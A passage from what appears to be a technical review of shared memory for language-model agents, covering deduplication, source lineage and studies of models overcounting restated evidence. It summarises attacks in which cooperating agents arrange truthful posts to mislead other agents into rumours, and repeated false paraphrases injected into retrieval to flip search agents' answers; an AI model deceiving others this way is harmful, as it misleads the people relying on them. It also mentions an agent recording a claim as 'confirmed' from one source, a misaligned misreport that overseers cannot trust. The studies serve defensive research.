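| 0.88 | Note, summary and digest; both objections | 3 | 1 | 78% |
| 0.75 | The whole family; both objections | 1 | 1 | 50% |

No threshold produces the correct 35%. The program catches the schedule as a duplicate only at a threshold below 0.78, which also merges the two objections. Independent witnesses who agree tend to write similar notes, while an agent that turns a message into a schedule changes most of the words. Finding out how often real entries overlap like this requires tests against their true origins.

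The assumption about contradictions is also optimistic. "Parts will arrive by 1 March" and "parts will not arrive by 1 March" differ by one word, so their vectors may be very close. *MELD* therefore blocks a merge if a separate check finds a contradiction, but it can still merge contradictory entries if the check misses the contradiction.

A language model in the fourth step could correct some of a threshold's errors, for instance by recognising that the schedule repeats the delivery date. But if the two objections have the same wording and neither names its source, using a model provides no more information about their origin than using a threshold.

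### Merging in storage and filtering at retrieval

MemX avoids irreversible errors by removing duplicates only from search results, not from the store. It ranks the candidates, keeps the highest-ranked entry from each group with identical text, and then allows at most one entry for each combination of type and tags. Finally, it cuts the list to the number of results requested. If it cut the list to five first and then removed four duplicates, the reading model would receive only one entry, even if other candidates could have filled the other four places.

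Another advantage of filtering at retrieval, which MemX doesn't use, is that a filter could decide whether an entry is a duplicate separately for each question. For a question about the delivery date, the assembly schedule only repeats other entries, but it is the only source for the order in which the parts go together. A merge in storage, by contrast, has to serve every future question. However, filtering doesn't stop the store from growing, and an agent that reads entries without going through the filter still finds all the copies.

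Sun's results depended heavily on the filtering rule. In two small test stores with tagged entries, the share of questions with a correct entry among the first three results rose from 94.6% to 97.3%, a gain of one question out of 37. On 220,349 untagged facts from LongMemEval, the full system found a correct entry among the first five results for 51.6% of 500 questions, compared with 56.6% for plain vector search.

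Sun attributes this drop to the tag rule, arguing that it treats all untagged entries as alike. This can't be the full explanation. If the rule had let only one entry through per question, the figure for the first five results could not have exceeded the 29.8% for the first result, as it did. The full system also added keyword search and a rule that withholds weak results, which may have caused part of the drop.

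Even when the tag rule works as intended, it is a poor way to select evidence. If agents gave all seven shipment entries the same type and the tag "delivery", a search would return only one of them, which could well be the sales representative's.

Other designs change the store but keep the originals, so a later check can undo a false merge. SLICE-Mem marks a duplicate as redundant without deleting its text. *MELD* links the matching entries without changing their content. *Mem++* (2026), a memory design for organisations, writes a new merged entry and moves the originals to an archive that searches don't reach. This function is off by default. Kim and colleagues, whose system does delete entries, recommend pairing it with reversible deletion or a change log.

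### What a merged entry must keep

A merged entry has to keep the conditions attached to a claim, such as the customs condition that appears only in the first note of the sales representative's message. The merging prompt in *MEMOIR* (2026) tells the language model to preserve every unique fact and, where entries conflict, to keep both statements with their conditions. The merged text replaces the originals only if at least 60% of the votes from a set of model judges are that nothing was lost and at least 45% of the content words survive. The word check alone would pass a text that had lost the customs condition and half of the other content words, so the judges have to catch such an omission.

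Preserving the text is still not enough for weighing the claim. Suppose that a program merges the sales representative's family into one entry and the two objections into another, and that two different agents recorded the objections. The weight an agent gives each side then depends on what the program stored with the text:

| Stored with the merged text | Yes | No | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
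| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Number of original entries | 5 | 2 | 86% |
| List of writers | 4 | 2 | 78% |
| List of root sources | 1 | 2 | 35% |

Recording the number of originals in a merged entry brings back the double counting that merging removed. A list of writers is better, but it can still make one source look like several. Four agents wrote about the sales representative's message, and it was the only source any of them had for the date. *Mem++* lists the author of every original, which works better in its own store, where a language model has written only the merged entries, than in one that agents fill by write-back.

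Only the list of root sources gives the right result. The list should keep each original entry's sources in a separate set, because combining them can exaggerate the support. For example, merging the first two entries about the shipment leaving the factory would produce one entry with three apparent supporters, although both originals may have taken the claim from the dispatcher alone. If a merged entry contains conflicting statements, each statement needs its own sources.

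A program can copy these lists only if the original entries have them. In a store without lineage, merging can still shorten the retrieved list, but an agent can't tell from the merged entry whether it came from one source or several.

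## The case for showing sources and leaving the weighing to the reading model

Counting root sources and merging duplicates both fix an entry's weight before the reading model receives it. The third remedy keeps every entry, labels it with its source and lets the model weigh it. The argument for it is that two entries from one source can differ a lot in value, in ways a fixed rule doesn't capture.

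Suppose the carrier keeps a tracking file that is right about the shipment 95% of the time, and an agent misreads the file 10% of the time. One agent reads it and stores "yes, by 1 March". From even odds, this raises the probability of yes to 86%. If a second agent copies that note, the probability should stay at 86%. If the second agent opens the file itself and also finds a yes, the probability should rise to 94%, because two agents are unlikely to both misread the file. Both entries have the same root source, so the count-once rule gives 86% either way. A capable model that sees "copied from entry 1" beside one note and "read from the tracking file" beside the other could tell the two cases apart.

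A designer could write an extra rule for second readings, but other exceptions would follow. A later report from the same source, for example, may add details that the first left out. Medical reviewers already handle this by judgment. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, calls for linking all reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. How much an entry depends on other sources also varies with the question, so no single weight suits an entry like the assembly schedule, which merely repeats the delivery date but is the only source for the order of assembly.

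### Labels and groups

The simplest version puts a field such as "source: sales representative's message" beside each entry. Grouping places all entries from one source in a single record, so the model doesn't have to match the labels itself. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) recommends removing exact copies within each group but keeping passages that complement one another. It assumes that an earlier process has already worked out which entries belong together.

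They also prove that passing on only the number of groups is not enough. For example, four entries might read "message about the gearboxes", "message about the housings", "arriving 1 March" and "arriving 8 March". Either way of pairing the dates with the parts gives two sources, but the pairing determines which part arrives first. The model therefore needs to see the contents of each group.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of grouping using 66 debatable claims with human-annotated evidence and 138 questions on which web pages disagree. In one test, they showed a model four 40-word passages from a single document, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. They then compared the likelihoods that the model assigned to the answers "yes" and "no".

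Across four small open models, splitting one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the passages came from four separate sources, joining them into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. Grouping also kept information that a short merged entry would have lost. A record with all four passages from a document raised the probability by 3 to 30 points more than a record with only one of them.

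Four records also carry more headers and identifiers than one. In a control, both versions therefore had six record slots and the same total length, and the 160 words filled either one slot or four. The effects kept their direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and four of the 16 confidence intervals included zero. Some of the original effect may have come from the extra headers and identifiers. The larger figures are still relevant in practice, because real entries also carry them.

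The direction was less consistent with paraphrased text. For 48 pairs of fictional products, the researchers wrote four texts that restated one marketing brief in different styles, and four based on separate laboratory, user-panel, endurance and service data. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer these texts supported. If models weighted each record equally, the first column would be positive and the second negative.

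| Model | Splitting one source into four records | Joining four sources into one record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | −5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | −3.0 |

The +4.3 for Qwen3-8B combines two large, opposite effects. Joining the four sources lowered the probability by 41 points with the evidence in one order and raised it by 50 with the order reversed. A designer who groups entries for this model would also have to test the order of the records.

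*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared labels with groups for an agent that must find its own evidence. The agent explores a network of linked notes about a fictional claim in up to six moves. Each finding has one source but may appear in several places, such as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. The correct verdict is "support", "refute" or "mixed", depending on which side has more distinct sources.

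The small model Qwen3-4B gave the correct verdict in 43% of cases when source nodes were visible without identifiers. Adding identifiers made no difference beyond the margin of error, but accuracy rose to 83% when software grouped the equivalent routes. Grouping also stopped the agent from wasting moves on findings it had already seen, so at least part of the gain came from better exploration rather than better weighing. On 188 real scientific claims, however, accuracy was about 17 points lower with groups than with identifiers. Every agent in those tests reached the only available document, so a failure to find the evidence can't explain the loss.

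### Instructions on how to count

A designer can also tell the model in the prompt to apply the count-once rule. To follow it, the model has to work out which entries share a source, count the sources on each side and use the result in its answer. Liu and colleagues tested these steps separately on three small models, using prompts that listed each record's source.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
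|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two records share a source | 59% | 54% | 50% |
| Count the sources behind one answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Say which answer has more sources | 51% | 49% | 52% |
| Pick the winner from a finished 2-to-1 tally | 100% | 99% | 75% |
| Answer a factual question with that tally supplied | 54% | 53% | 57% |
| Do all the steps from the original records | 50% | 50% | 49% |

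The models did little better than guessing when they had to read the links themselves. Software could read the links for them, but the fifth row shows that this would not have been enough. The tally favoured each answer equally often, so a model that ignored it would score about 50%, and these models scored close to that. The fourth row shows that they could read a tally, but they hardly used it when it came with a factual question, possibly because they relied on what they had learned about the facts in training.

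These results fit both research groups' finding that source labels plus a count-once instruction did little to reduce the effects of repetition in most of the small models they tried. The results leave open how larger models respond to the same instruction.

### Training a model to discount restatements

Training can target this behaviour directly. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on artificial yes-or-no questions. Each prompt gives the lineage of every report and each source's past record of right and wrong measurements. Applying Bayes' rule to this information gives an exact target that depends only on the distinct observations.

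Take a source that was right 12 times and wrong 6 times. The method adds one to each count, which gives an expected accuracy of 13/20, or 65%. With even prior odds, the target for different kinds of second report is then:

| Reports, all saying yes | Odds for yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 13/7 = 1.86 | 65% |
| The same measurement and any number of copies | 1.86 | 65% |
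| Two measurements by the same source | (13 × 14)/(7 × 8) = 3.25 | 76% |
| Measurements by two sources with the same record | (13/7)² = 3.45 | 78% |

A second measurement by the same source is worth slightly less than one by a new source, because the same source's uncertain accuracy affects both of its measurements. A rule of one vote per person would give the third row 65%, so this target distinguishes a copy from a fresh observation, as supporters of the third remedy want.

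The training used sets of matched prompts. When two prompts differed only in added copies, it penalised any change in the model's answer. When a prompt added a new observation, the answer had to move by the correct amount, whether or not copies had come before it. A control version of each model learned only from the correct probabilities for individual prompts.

After eight rounds of copies, the control's answers had drifted by 1.01 log-odds units for Qwen and 1.11 for Phi. A drift of 1.01 would turn a 50% judgment into 73%. The matched training reduced the drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi, and cut the error in responding to new evidence by 41% and 44%.

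A model could avoid drift by ignoring every later report. To check for this, Huang and colleagues compared prompts in which a report had the same author and outcome but was either a copy or a new measurement. On average, the control models' responses to the two differed by only 3% to 7% of the correct amount, compared with 77% to 78% after the matched training.

This is the clearest evidence for training, but it comes from an easy setting. The lineage was always correct, the questions were artificial and the models had about four billion parameters. The matched training also used 13 versions of each problem while the control used only seven, so the extra variety may explain some of the gain.

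Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to explore as well as to judge. They gave Qwen3-4B 500 practice cases and a reward with five parts:

R = verdict + 0.4 × source count + 0.4 × coverage − 0.4 × repetition − 0.05 × moves

The verdict part is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The next two reward the agent for counting its sources correctly and for reaching distinct sources, and the last two penalise repeated visits and long searches.

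The trained agent was 41.5 points more accurate on fictional claims than the untrained agent that saw source identifiers, and the share of its moves spent revisiting a known source was 36.9 points lower. But the share of available sources it reached was also 8.3 points lower, because it had learned to stop after about two moves. When a claim had five supporting sources and one opposing source, the trained agent reached about a third of the six, while the untrained agent reached more than four fifths.

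Stopping early is a problem because finding one source on each side doesn't show whether the evidence is balanced or whether four more supporting sources remain unread. The test partly rewarded early stopping because "mixed" was the correct verdict in three of the four conditions. An agent that always answered "mixed" would have scored 75%, compared with the trained agent's 87%.

On the scientific claims, the trained agent again repeated itself less, by 36 points, but its accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Training also did little to improve how the model weighed evidence. In a separate test with all the evidence in view, showing one source through five routes instead of one still raised the trained model's confidence by 7.4 points, almost exactly as much as before training. The researchers trained each version once, so another run could turn out differently. Some parts of the reward also had unexpected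 effects. For example, an agent trained without the coverage reward reached more sources than one trained with it.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained search agents not to be swayed by repetition. Their agents answer questions from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, searching up to four times and receiving three passages each time. The researchers added up to eight paraphrases of a false answer and left the passage with the true answer in place. Eight paraphrases overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that existing agents had got right without them.

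The result depended on whether the agent found the true passage. Agents that had found it gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time against eight paraphrases, about the same as against one. Agents that had not found it gave the false answer 70% to 85% of the time. The paraphrases filled the top search results, and the agents stopped looking. This comparison was not randomised, and the passage may have been easier to find for simpler questions. But the result matches the shipment example in which all five retrieved entries come from the sales representative's family. In such cases the model never receives the objections, so no label or instruction can help it weigh them.

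Yang and colleagues therefore varied the collection during training. Some versions repeated a false answer and others a true one in the same words, so the agent could not tell which was right from the style or the number of copies. Other versions changed the true passage or removed it, in which case the agent should decline to answer. The agent first learned from example searches that continued past the paraphrases to the original passage. In the second stage, it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer backed by that passage, 0 for declining a question it could have answered and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has the passage and is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p)λ. Answering is better than declining when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1.

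After training, three models followed the false claim in 29% to 31% of cases with eight paraphrases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than for seven published search agents. The share of searches that reached the original passage nearly quadrupled, but only to 26% or 27%. The skill also carried over to two retrievers that the agents had not trained with. The method requires no lineage records, so it could suit a store that lacks them. If the store contains only restatements, though, the agent can do no better than decline to answer.

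Another option is to reward an agent for citing independent sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a separate model to check whether an answer's citations trace back to at least two root sources and whether the answer deals properly with conflicts. They used its scores as the only reward for an agent that wrote answers from fixed search results. An independent judge's average rating rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 3 means the citations failed the independence check. The reward did not measure whether the answers were true, so the higher rating is evidence of better sourcing but does not show that the agent's conclusions improved.

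### Recognising shared origin without using it

All three forms rely on the model using the information it has about sources. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a much larger model than those above, could identify a shared source and still count it twice. In one of their cases, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

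When the researchers asked which addition was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten calls. But when they gave it one addition at a time and asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five separate calls. The same happened in the other two cases of this kind, on an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

Three cases are a small sample, and the repeated calls show only that the model responds consistently to the same text. The first task also draws attention to shared origin, while the second leaves the model to consider it unprompted. This is still a fair test for shared memory, because an agent asked about a delivery date would not normally also be asked which notes share a source. The experiment measured false claims of independence, but it doesn't show how often they lead to a wrong final verdict.

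In two further cases from the study, the researchers labelled each report with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In each case, GPT-5.5's error fell from four calls in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. The researchers added the labels and the instruction together, so either alone might have been enough. Results for the four smaller models were mixed, partly because many of their outputs failed the format checks.

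Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap across 13 models. Their scenarios have two conflicting sources, one with a better record of past accuracy. The researchers first asked which source had the better record. They then swapped the records and measured how often the model's choice changed. In a related test, they varied whether the reports came from independent evidence. The last two columns give the effects in percentage points.

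| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the more reliable source, but this had no effect on its choices. The recognition scores in the table only measure reliability, so they don't show whether the models also detected shared origins. The last column is still some evidence against the view that a capable model can take over the weighing. Independence had a large effect on GPT-5.4 and almost none on the newer GPT-6 Sol, which may be because GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record. Even so, a team that replaced one model with the other could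 change how its agents weigh evidence without changing any memory entries.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change these habits in three Qwen models by restating the facts, arranging the evidence in a structured record and adding a principle for weighing it. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, adding the principle to the structured record increased the effect of source reliability by 39 and 47 points. The 9-billion-parameter model barely changed its use of reliability, but it did change its response to shared origin. Presentation and instructions can therefore alter how a model weighs evidence, though they may alter a different part of the weighing than the designer intended.

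A team can test whether its model uses source labels by changing only those labels. In the shipment example, the team would show the model the seven entries twice, once with the five "yes" entries traced to the sales representative's message and once with each of the five traced to a separate source. If every source is right 65% of the time, the model's probability of delivery by 1 March should be about 35% in the first version and 86% in the second. If the model gives nearly the same answer to both, it is not using the labels.

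## Whether language models count restatements as new evidence

The three remedies are worth using only if a language model without them gives restatements too much weight. In the shipment example, the model's estimate should be the same whether the store holds one entry from the sales representative or five.

Researchers can test whether a model counts restatements as new evidence by showing it one passage, adding restatements of that passage and checking whether its answer changes. They can also compare the effect of several restatements with that of the same number of independent passages. A model could respond more strongly to the independent passages and still overcount the restatements, for example by giving each restatement half the weight of an independent passage.

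Tests published in 2026 gave mixed results. In some, a second copy of a text was enough to reverse a model's answer, while in others eight copies had little more effect than one.

### When the question is still open

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared paraphrases with independent passages. The test collection, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. Naphade searched Google for an affirmative and a negative version of each question, used two language models to label each document's position, and kept its most relevant paragraph. The models under test saw the paragraphs without sources or dates.

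The repetition test used 200 of the questions. The model first answered without any documents and then received up to ten passages that all opposed its answer. The passages came from different documents in one condition and were machine-written paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Model | Answers reversed by paraphrases | Answers reversed by distinct passages | Average number needed, paraphrases | Average number needed, distinct passages |
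|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.5% | 67.6% | 2.01 | 1.52 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 75.6% | 63.7% | 2.24 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.8% | 62.9% | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 67.3% | 1.95 | 1.34 |

Paraphrases reversed more answers than distinct passages did in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points, but the design may have widened the gap. GroupQA averages only about 4.6 passages on each side of a question, so many questions had fewer than ten distinct opposing passages, whereas a model can write any number of paraphrases. The web documents also varied in quality. The labelling models rated three quarters of them as weak, and a weak passage may reduce the effect of a strong one. With 200 questions, a gap of six or seven points could also be partly due to chance.

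The averages for paraphrases, which cover only the answers that the passages reversed, are better evidence of overcounting. If restatements had no weight, the first version would have caused every reversal, and each average would be exactly 1. The averages were 1.67 to 2.24, so some answers changed only after the model had read the same argument again. A few of these reversals may have happened because a later paraphrase was clearer than the first, or because the model's answer was already unstable.

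The effect was weaker when Naphade started with one passage on each side, and the models needed more evidence before they changed their answers. As more passages were added, paraphrases lost persuasiveness faster than distinct passages in Llama-3.1-70B, but in smaller models the paraphrases were sometimes still more persuasive. In the shipment example, repetition should therefore do less damage when the retrieved entries include the dispatcher's objection, though it may still do some.

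*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes the same error in language models that judge news claims. When "unsure" was an option, two of the models, phi4 and Gemini Pro, chose it after reading a single report but moved to "true" after reading copies of that report. The checking agent in the purchasing office made this error when it stored "confirmed" after reading three versions of one message.

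### When the copy competes with a more credible source

Source labels should help, because a model that sees the same name on two entries has the information to treat them as one report. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places, products and similar subjects. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions are equally plausible. Because the subjects are fictional, a model can't settle the conflict from its training data. The researchers had each model choose between the two values and measured the probability it assigned to each.

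When each table appeared once, the models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media version in three arrangements. The last column gives the average size of the change from the case with no repetition or majority.

| Social media version | Which version the models preferred | Change, in percentage points |
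|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | Social media | 33.9 |
| One table that names both accounts | Government | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | Social media | 30.0 |

The number of tables mattered far more than the number of sources. Repeating a table from the same account had nearly as much effect as adding a table from a second account, and all 13 models switched to the social media version in both cases. But when both accounts appeared above a single table, the second account made little difference. The models therefore overcounted a repeated source and may also have undercounted two sources that agreed. This is a problem for merging, because models could give a merged entry the weight of one source even when it correctly lists two root sources.

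The models may have treated the second table as new evidence, or they may be more likely to produce any answer that appears twice in their input. Schuster and colleagues lean towards the latter explanation, since the second table came from the same account and added no new source. Either tendency would make an agent's decisions worse, but the remedies would differ. Better labels could correct a mistaken count of sources, whereas a tendency to reproduce repeated text might persist until software removed the extra copies.

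Repetition influenced the models most when neither version named a source, so the models did make some use of the names. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of each option's sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. These instructions weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference for the government source.

The news judges in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* also responded unevenly to labels. A provenance table worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, while neither affected phi4's judgments. The two locally run judges gave weight to the variety of news outlets but did not reliably detect whether the reports were independent. In a shared store, the names of the different agents that wrote the entries could mislead a model in the same way.

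### Training a model to ignore a repeated table

Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match it. Each training example has two prompts, U, in which both tables appear once, and R, in which one of them appears twice. The student learns by reducing this loss:

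L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term has four times the weight and penalises the student when its answer to the repeated version differs from the teacher's answer to the unrepeated one.

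Schuster and colleagues trained the student model on 1,500 pairs of tables, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. They tested it on other fictional subjects and on two types of source it hadn't seen in training, government bodies and social media accounts. They also added a prompt that told the student to consider credibility.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.6 |
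| Government against no source | Preference for government without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | Effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Government against social media | Preference for government without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |

After training, the effect of repetition fell by nearly 80% in both tests, averaged over seven training runs. Before training, Gemma-3-4B preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points, so even a small effect was enough to reverse its preference. The size of the repetition effect, 33 points, is therefore more informative than the reversal.

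The training examples never included two different sources that agreed, so the student could have done well by ignoring any second table with the same content. The results give some reason to suspect that it did, because training made its responses to two accounts above one table more similar to its responses to two accounts with a table each. Huang and colleagues instead trained their model both to ignore copies and to respond to new observations. A shared store needs both abilities, or it would lose the port clerk's objection along with the restatements.

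### When the first report has already decided the answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that exact copies had much less effect. They gave nine models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, followed by a tool message reporting a wrong result. In the repetition test, the same message appeared one, two, four or eight times in a row.

The study measured how far the messages raised the odds of the wrong value over the correct one from their level before any message. It expressed the change in nats, the units of the natural logarithm of the odds. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a report from a source that is right 65% of the time adds 0.62 nats. Eight independent messages of equal strength would produce eight times the shift of one.

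| Model | Shift after one message | Shift after eight copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 14.9 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.0 | 17.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.0 | 24.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.6 | 28.6 | +6.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.6 | 12.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 43.6 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 46.3 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.2 | 43.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 25.7 | +2.7 |

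None of the models came close to counting eight messages as eight separate reports. Repetition raised confidence most clearly in Gemma-4-E4B, but even there the seven extra copies together added only about a quarter as much as the first message. In the Llama models and the larger Gemma, confidence was slightly lower after eight messages than after one.

This strong discounting doesn't always mean that a model recognised the copies. From their results for single messages, Kawada and Kellis had predicted that even new messages would each add only 9% to 53% as much as the one before, depending on the model. For actual copies, the estimated figure was at most 9% in eight models and 19% in Gemma-4-E4B, so most models discounted copies more than predicted for new messages. For Qwen3-32B, however, the predicted and estimated figures were both 9%.

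Different messages also added less than they would if the models treated them as independent. Measured in nats, the contributions of independent reports add up, but each nat of shift from the first message reduced the second message's contribution by 0.39 to 0.71 nats. The models therefore seem to have discounted some new evidence along with the copies.

The first message's effect was already so large that it left little room for the copies to add to it. Even the smallest initial shift in the table, 14.6 nats, multiplies the odds of the wrong value by more than two million. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine models accepted a wrong value more often when a user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". An entry in shared memory that presents a guess as a tool's output could therefore mislead an agent without any repetition.

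Copies also mattered less in other tests when one report was enough for the model to decide. Gemini Flash, one of the news judges, tended to accept a claim after a single report, which *Copies Are Not Confirmations* gives as the reason it benefited least from removing copies. Extra paraphrases made little difference to the *EchoSpec* agents that had found the true passage.

### When several agents read the same feed

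Agents can also repeat a source by drawing the same conclusion from it. If five agents read the same entries and each stores that conclusion, a later agent finds five supporting notes. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied a similar case using simulated social media feeds and 1,090 rumours about six news events. Three cooperating agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, selected truthful posts and arranged them to suggest each rumour without stating it as fact. For a café siege in Sydney, for instance, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the agents reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages.

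Each of 14 models read a feed in five separate runs, acting as five analysts. Twelve accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of reaching a joint decision. A majority vote among the analysts still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A language-model judge that received the feed and all the analysts' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

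The vote failed because the analysts weren't independent. If five analysts each had an independent 70% chance of accepting a false rumour, a majority would accept it 84% of the time. The observed rates were no higher than is typical for single analysts, which suggests that the five runs mostly succeeded or failed together. Five analysts who share a feed may provide little more evidence than one. But software counted these votes, so the result doesn't show that a language model overcounts.

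The judge is more relevant because it read the reports and formed its own opinion. Hu and colleagues warn that it could mistake agreement among the reports for corroboration. However, the judge might have accepted a rumour from the misleading feed alone. A fair test would give the same judge the feed alone, then with one report, then with all five. The feeds were also built to deceive, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about ordinary memory stores.

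The study does show that an extra review by a model that can see the original material may not correct an unsupported inference. Software that checked whether any single post directly established the claim did better. When Hu and colleagues gave the software's assessment to four models, the models' decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

### Why the results differ

Three of these studies tested Llama-3.1-70B. Paraphrases reversed 70% of its answers in GroupQA, and repeating a table made it stop favoring the government source, but eight copies of a tool's message influenced it slightly less than one copy did. These results must therefore differ largely because the tests differ, not because of the model.

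The results most likely differ because the copies had to compete with different things. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the model faced two equally plausible tables and had no knowledge of its own, so a small influence could decide its answer. In the arithmetic test, no message supported the correct value, and the first report had already produced a very large shift. The format may also have mattered, because eight identical outputs in a row look like one program run eight times, which tells a reader nothing new, whereas two tables in a list of search results could be separate records.

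Exact copies had a large effect in one test and almost none in the other, so differences in wording don't explain the contrast. Rewording could still make restatements harder to recognise, but none of the three studies compared exact copies with paraphrases. The evidence on labels is clearer, as the tests by Schuster and colleagues and in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggest that source information reduces overcounting in some models without eliminating it.

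Among the open-weight models, size made little consistent difference. Repetition changed the preference of all 13 models in the table test, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Naphade found that larger models change their answers less when they read documents, with the change shrinking by about a third between 1 and 70 billion parameters on a curve fitted to ten models. But a model that responds less to all evidence hasn't necessarily learned to discount copies. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did best. They weighed copies and paraphrases almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires when Shao and colleagues gave them every value needed for the calculation. Such help may be essential, since GPT-5.5 counted one medical trial twice when it had to notice the shared origin itself in Krishna and colleagues' experiment.

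The studies also measured different things. A count of reversed answers includes a rise in probability from 49% to 51% but not one from 10% to 45%. A change near certainty looks small as a probability but can be large in nats. A model that moves from 50% to 80% has shifted by 1.4 nats, less than the increase from extra copies in five of the nine models in the arithmetic test. The comparison is rough, because one study scored a single letter and the other a whole number. Still, extra copies that add little to the effect of an already decisive message could be enough to change the answer to a close question. This can't explain the Llama results, because extra copies slightly reduced the shift in those models.

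A forced choice can also hide doubt. In Schuster and colleagues' tables, the correct response to an unresolved conflict would often be that the question can't be answered. When the researchers offered this option in a test without repetition, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables named their sources. A model that can't express doubt may choose the repeated answer merely to break a tie. The news judges that moved from "unsure" to "true" are stronger evidence on this point because they could have stayed unsure.

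Asking a model what influenced its answer can't replace these measurements. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then checked by removing each document in turn. The model named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions.

### Which conditions resemble shared memory

No single test reproduces a store that agents fill by write-back, but each shares some of its features.

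| Feature | Usual situation in shared memory | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Agents summarise or reword what they read | Naphade's paraphrases |
| Sources | Labels are missing or incomplete | Naphade's unlabelled passages |
| Prior knowledge | The model knows nothing about a private fact, such as a delivery date | Schuster and colleagues' fictional subjects |
| Opposing evidence | One or two entries may disagree, if the retriever returns them | Naphade's passages on both sides |
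| Possible answers | The agent may wait or ask for more information | The "unsure" option in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* |
| Exact repetition | An agent stores the same tool output several times | Kawada and Kellis' repeated messages |

Most of these features appear in the tests where restatements changed judgments. The reassuring result for exact copies applies mainly to texts that software can already find and remove easily. A summary, a schedule and a note containing the word "confirmed" are more like the paraphrases than the exact copies, and an agent reading about a shipment can't check them against its own knowledge.

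Li, Yao and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles write-back, but overcounting may not explain the drop in accuracy they found. The reading model may have counted restatements as new evidence, or it may have seen too little of the verified answer because derived entries took up most of the retrieved list. Counting sources correctly would fix only the first problem.

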